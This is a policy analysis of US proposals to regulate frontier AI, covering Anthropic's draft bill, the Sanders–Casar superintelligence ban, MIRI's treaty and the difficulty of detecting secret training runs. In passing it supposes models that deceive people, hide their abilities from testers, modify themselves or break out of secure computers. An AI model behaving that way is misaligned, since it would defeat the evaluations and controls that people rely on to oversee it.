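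Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, had given the company's main answer in October. He said the draft put Anthropic's June proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. He said pre-emption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and should come only with a very strong federal standard. The draft's wording on this had been "not precise enough", and Anthropic would revise it, partly to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that put no limits on state or federal regulation.

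This explains why the draft contained no waiting period. It is less convincing on the power to block models, since the FRONTIER Act already had a stronger version in July. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also from thezvi, adds that a company's opening request to Congress tends to become the most it can get. If Anthropic starts by asking for weak powers, legislators who want stronger ones have to answer the objection that even the safety-minded company doesn't think them necessary.

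He also thought the timing was deliberate, because a Republican Congress would soon hold its last session before the winners of the midterm elections took their seats. Internal papers from Philip Morris revealed that its executives had similar reasons for wanting a tobacco law in 2001. But nobody has published such papers from Anthropic, and a company that wanted a law quickly because it thought the danger was close would also have acted then.

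Some of Anthropic's record counts in its favour. It supported SB 53 in 2025, when it could have waited for Congress, and its chief executive has now publicly asked for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's training runs. Still, SB 53 requires little new of a company like Anthropic, which had already published a safety plan, and a request made in an essay places no burden on the company until there is a bill.

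The opposite complaint is that strict rules would suit Anthropic too well. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, criticised Amodei's essay, arguing that regulating frontier companies lets the established ones write the rules and shut others out. The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework weaken this argument, because a rival would face the rules only after it had grown large. By then, though, it might be competing with companies that had helped to write them.

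Amodei has promised to make a law based on his principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. The law would leave states largely free to go further. Bullock proposed testing this promise by having someone write the strong federal bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

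## Whether a ban on superintelligence would reduce the danger

Congress already has a bill much stricter than Anthropic's draft. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence, but it would also create a licensing system for models just below that level.

### What the bill would do

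The bill would ban some weaker systems as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions. He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

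The temporary pause would cover a much larger group of systems. It would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

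| Type of system | During the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned | Banned |
| Systems with the listed dangerous abilities | Banned or restricted | Banned or restricted |
| Other systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | No training, changes or new releases | Allowed with a charter and approval |
| Other, smaller systems | Outside the pause | Outside the charter system |

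People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a penalty the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

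The pause could be short or very long, depending on who runs the government. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A president who disliked the pause could try to end it quickly by staffing the department and issuing weak rules, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty.

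Neither the House nor the Senate version has got out of committee. On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Gioino says Sanders will then have a Senate majority behind him (*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026), but some of that majority may not support the bill. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto them. In September Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence and not restrain it.

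### Campaigns in other countries

Some British parliamentarians want a similar ban. One of them, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He argued that a sovereign country can't allow anyone to develop such a threat to its security. His argument supports banning superintelligence in Britain even if other countries don't, because one that escaped control in a British data centre might do its first damage in Britain. The argument is weaker if the danger is worldwide.

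ControlAI, the British group that criticised responsible scaling policies, campaigns for these bans and says it is working with legislators in other countries. Its head, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The group distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, the abilities that could lead to it, such as improving other AI systems or breaking out of a secure computer. A government that banned only superintelligence would have to recognise it in time. Banning the precursors as well would let the government step in earlier.

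The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and monitored runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the treaty would last until AI development could proceed safely.

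### Defining superintelligence before it exists

Superintelligence is hard to define in a criminal law because nobody has seen it. Suppose the law bans any model that beats people at more than half of 100 kinds of mental work, chosen by testers to represent human ability. Splitting mathematics into ten subjects while counting nursing as one might raise a model's total from 49 to 51 and make it illegal. The testers would also have to decide which people to compare the model with, since it might know more chemistry than almost any adult but less than a good professional chemist. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids, and judges are likely to look closely at a vague one that carries 20 years in prison.

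A company also can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained it, so it could build a banned system before anyone knows that it is one. The department could have the system destroyed, but that may be too late if the system can disempower humanity.

Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less useful by telling his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. If this usage catches on, voters may think that a ban on superintelligence would cover ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

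Legislators can avoid much of this by regulating what goes into a model, such as the number of operations used to train it. Developers can estimate that number in advance by multiplying together six, the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) used at a time, and the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model learns from. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Amazon's new model, Ergo, uses 55 billion parameters at a time. By this rule, such a model would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 30 trillion tokens. Its developer would know the parameter and token counts before training began, so it couldn't exceed the limit by accident.

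But the amount of computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took more than 10²⁵ operations, and few people now worry that it will disempower humanity. A permanent ban above that threshold would forbid many useful models, which is a good reason for the bill to allow them with a charter. A model trained with less computing power could also be dangerous if its developers had found a better way to train it.

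Precursors are closer to the danger but harder to define. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie, so a literal ban on systems that can deceive people would cover products already on sale. The department would need a test to ban only skilful, deliberate deception, and a deceptive model might hide its skill from the testers. Recursive self-improvement is also a matter of degree, because engineers already use AI to write the code for its successors. Amodei proposes a fixed wait before a company may use a new model in research, which is easier to enforce than a rule against AI "improving itself".

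So the bill could work without a perfect definition of superintelligence. If the charters worked well, officials would stop a dangerous project long before prosecutors had to prove that it had produced a superintelligence. But those officials would have to judge how dangerous an unfinished model would become. Westover and Sheffield's worry about auditors under pressure therefore applies to the Sanders–Casar bill as well as to Amodei's plan.

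### Finding a secret training run

The historical bans worked best when there were few producers, visible inputs and ways to detect cheating. AI development currently meets these conditions better than most people would expect of software, because a frontier model needs many specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of Nvidia's, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Governments could count new chips as they left the factory and require owners to report the chips' locations.

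A developer secretly breaking a ban would need roughly 2,900 H100 chips to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, assuming each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that. With cooling, the chips would use about four megawatts, as much as 3,000 American homes, and someone might be able to hide them in a warehouse. A run 100 times larger would be very difficult to hide, because finishing it in the same time would take 290,000 chips and about 400 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station.

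These numbers won't stay the same, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. If that continued, a cheat could match each of these runs in 100 days with far fewer chips:

| Run to be matched | Now | In 3 years | In 5 years |
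|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 chips | 130 | 16 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 chips | 13,000 | 1,600 |

The plausible range for this estimate is about 5 to 14 months. A pause would probably slow the trend, because researchers find many of these improvements by running large experiments. But if the trend continued at anything like this rate, inspectors could be unable within several years to detect training runs that match the results of today's largest. Superintelligence might need much more computing power than any model so far, which would give inspectors more time.

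The bill allows for this by having the department adjust its threshold every year. At Epoch's rate, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ after one year to cover equally capable models. As it fell, the department would have to supervise more companies, including many that were doing nothing unusual.

MIRI's limit of 16 chips has the same problem. Today 16 H100s would take about five years to do the 10²⁴ operations that the treaty forbids. In five years, if the trend continues, the same chips could achieve in 100 days what a run of 10²⁵ operations achieves today. This helps explain why the treaty also restricts research. That is its least attractive part, because policing research would be far more intrusive than counting chips and would conflict with free speech.

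Another proposal is to make chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a few chips can answer a user's question. Chips with slow connections to each other could therefore be useful for running a hospital's diagnostic model but nearly useless for secretly training a superintelligence. If new chips were made this way, inspectors could concentrate on the older ones.

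Millions of those older chips exist, though, and they will work for years. The limited chips could also help with training. In part of modern training, a model attempts problems and then learns from its best answers, and the limited chips could help with the attempts because these are much the same as ordinary use. Researchers might also invent training methods that need less communication between chips.

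Sanders has also proposed controlling data centres, a more visible input. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would stop the construction of new ones until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors could easily find building sites the size of several football pitches. But companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and the moratorium would delay buildings meant for other kinds of computing. It would also limit the growth of harmless uses of AI as well as dangerous ones.

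Anyone who broke the ban would also have to trust their staff. The Los Angeles Times reports that employees of several AI companies have backed the Sanders–Casar bill. They include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of current development. A company that broke the ban would probably employ some people like this, and any of them could expose it with a phone call. A government project could choose its staff more carefully and threaten their families. Biopreparat, for example, employed thousands of people for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected.

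The table applies the five conditions from the historical bans to AI. The ratings are again rough judgements.

| | Large training runs now | If training becomes much cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | No |
| Visible inputs | Yes, chips and power | Hardly |
| Good substitutes | Partly, weaker AI | Partly |
| Weak demand | No | No |
| Breaches detectable | Usually | Rarely |

Demand is a serious weakness. A government that believes superintelligence would give it command of the world won't be satisfied with a good chatbot.

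### Whether development would move abroad

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. If American companies stopped, their Chinese rivals could carry on and might hire some American researchers. The danger would then continue under a government that American voters can't influence.

An American ban would still slow development, because most of the leading developers are American and rivals learn from their published methods and from the answers their models give. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have to make the next advances themselves. But a follower only a few months behind would soon reach the same point, so the ban might delay superintelligence by months rather than decades.

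Trump describes AI as a contest that one country will win, and he wants the United States to stay ahead. Staying ahead makes sense if the winner can control what it builds. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and each government has a selfish reason to hold back. A treaty is therefore easier to reach if both governments believe in the danger, because a government that doesn't has little reason to sign.

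Sanders compares banning superintelligence with nuclear arms control, and notes that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty banned a whole class of land-based missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors watch. The treaty is a better precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. It also shows that rivals can give up weapons they value even when they distrust each other.

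The comparison with the missile treaty has limits. A missile has one purpose, but a data centre that can train a forbidden model also has legal uses, such as weather forecasting. Each government knew fairly well what the other's missiles could do, but neither knows how close the other is to superintelligence. The treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Cheating on that scale was dangerous but survivable, and people might not survive even one successful breach of a superintelligence ban.

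In the earlier example of cumulative risk, a leaky ban was the safest policy if secret developers built three generations of AI and the most dangerous if they built four. Chip controls could reduce the number of generations built in secret, so the case for a ban depends heavily on whether those controls work. They would be easier to introduce while a secret developer still needs tens of thousands of chips.

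The sponsors' bill would make it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. In September, Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspectors checking whether a laboratory followed a safety standard would learn much of what they would need to know to enforce a ban.

### What people would give up

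A ban would also deprive people of whatever good superintelligence might have done. Amodei suggested in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If a ban delayed a cure for a fatal disease by ten years, everyone who died of the disease in those years would have a strong complaint.

Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. Companies could keep selling models they had already released, and scientists could build specialised models below the threshold. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how useful a narrow system can be. But nobody knows how many of the hoped-for cures need a superintelligence, or therefore how many a ban would prevent.

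Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, claims that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little. To test this, suppose that superintelligence would bring the same benefit every year for the next 100 years, but with a 10% chance of a catastrophe at the start that leaves no benefit. The expected total is 90 years of benefit. Waiting five years leaves at most 95, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to less than about 5.3%. If the benefits would last 1,000 years instead, lowering the risk to about 9.5% would be enough.

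This arithmetic supports Grace if people care about a long future and use the delay to make AI safer. It leaves out the deaths and suffering in the catastrophe itself, and counting them would strengthen her case. Someone who is dying now and cares mainly about the next five years could reasonably disagree.

A permanent ban is harder to defend than a delay. Even if it worked perfectly, it would remove the benefits of superintelligence along with the 10% risk of catastrophe. At that level of risk, a ban would be worthwhile only if weaker AI could provide more than 90% of those benefits. If the risk were 50%, weaker AI would need to provide just over half. So people who think a catastrophe is very likely have much more reason to support a permanent ban than people who think it merely possible.

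A "permanent" law lasts only until a later legislature changes it. Americans put alcohol Prohibition in their Constitution and repealed it after less than 14 years. The mistake that Grace worries about would be harder to correct than a mistaken ban, because changing the law would not undo the creation of a superintelligence. But a ban can outlast its reasons, as critics say the whaling moratorium has. Stating in the law what evidence would justify lifting the ban would reduce this risk, although it would also give companies something specific to lobby over.

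A pause might also help the companies that are already ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their released models, while a new company couldn't train a large model to compete with them. Once the pause ended, established companies would have the lawyers and money to apply for charters. But they couldn't improve their products during the pause, so a small company that found a better training method might catch up without crossing the threshold. Existing companies are unlikely to welcome the pause, because they would also lose much of the expected growth that investors have paid for.

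The charters could also give companies the standing that Philip Morris wanted from the FDA. A strict ban on superintelligence could make models just outside it look more respectable, because the public might assume that any model the government allowed must be safe.

### Amodei's case against stopping

Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that the recipe for the technology is too simple to suppress. In his view, if one company stopped, others would soon build powerful AI, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

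If stopping is undesirable, it would be wrong even if every country agreed, but if it is desirable and merely infeasible, governments should look for ways to make it feasible. Amodei has said that a joint pause would be better if it could be enforced, so at least part of his objection is practical.

He may be right that nobody can suppress the knowledge of how to build superintelligence, but building it at present also takes tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories. Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people have often held back technologies that somebody could have profited from, such as human cloning. Her examples show that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely for AI, since no company ever expected to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year from human cloning.

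The objection about authoritarian countries also applies to Amodei's own plan. If American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in research, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. He evidently thinks this risk is acceptable for a short wait but not for a ban. That is consistent, but the dispute is then about how long the United States can safely slow down, and he does not say how long a delay would have to be for the danger from China to outweigh the danger from haste.

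He also argues that researchers can learn to control powerful models by studying them. A ban at today's level would still let them study existing models, which he himself says are full of useful evidence. But if some dangers appear only in more capable models, a permanent ban would prevent researchers from investigating them, and whoever eventually broke the ban would know no more about those dangers than we do now. Supporters of a ban can reply that this is a reason to advance in small steps later, once researchers understand present models much better.

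In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, lists three things that help a civilisation deal with dangerous AI: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", which is the ability to hold development back when necessary. Such a plan requires all three. Restraint gains time for the other two, but if safety research stands still, the ban must be permanent. If researchers can't evaluate the risk, nobody will know when it is safe to lift the ban. And if nobody can hold development back, a correct warning that the next model is too dangerous won't stop it from being built.

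OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, moved some way towards restraint on 30 November when they called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as Phillips reports. They want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. If no company could show this, the rule would work as a ban, but an agency could lift it without a vote in Congress.

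That difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Under a ban, supporters of superintelligence would have to persuade a majority of legislators to change the law, and the ban would stay in place if legislators did nothing. Under Altman and Brockman's rule, supporters would need to persuade only the people who judged the safeguards, and they could try again with every model. An agency could respond faster than a legislature to good evidence of safety, but also to pressure from a company with a finished model and investors who wanted their money back.
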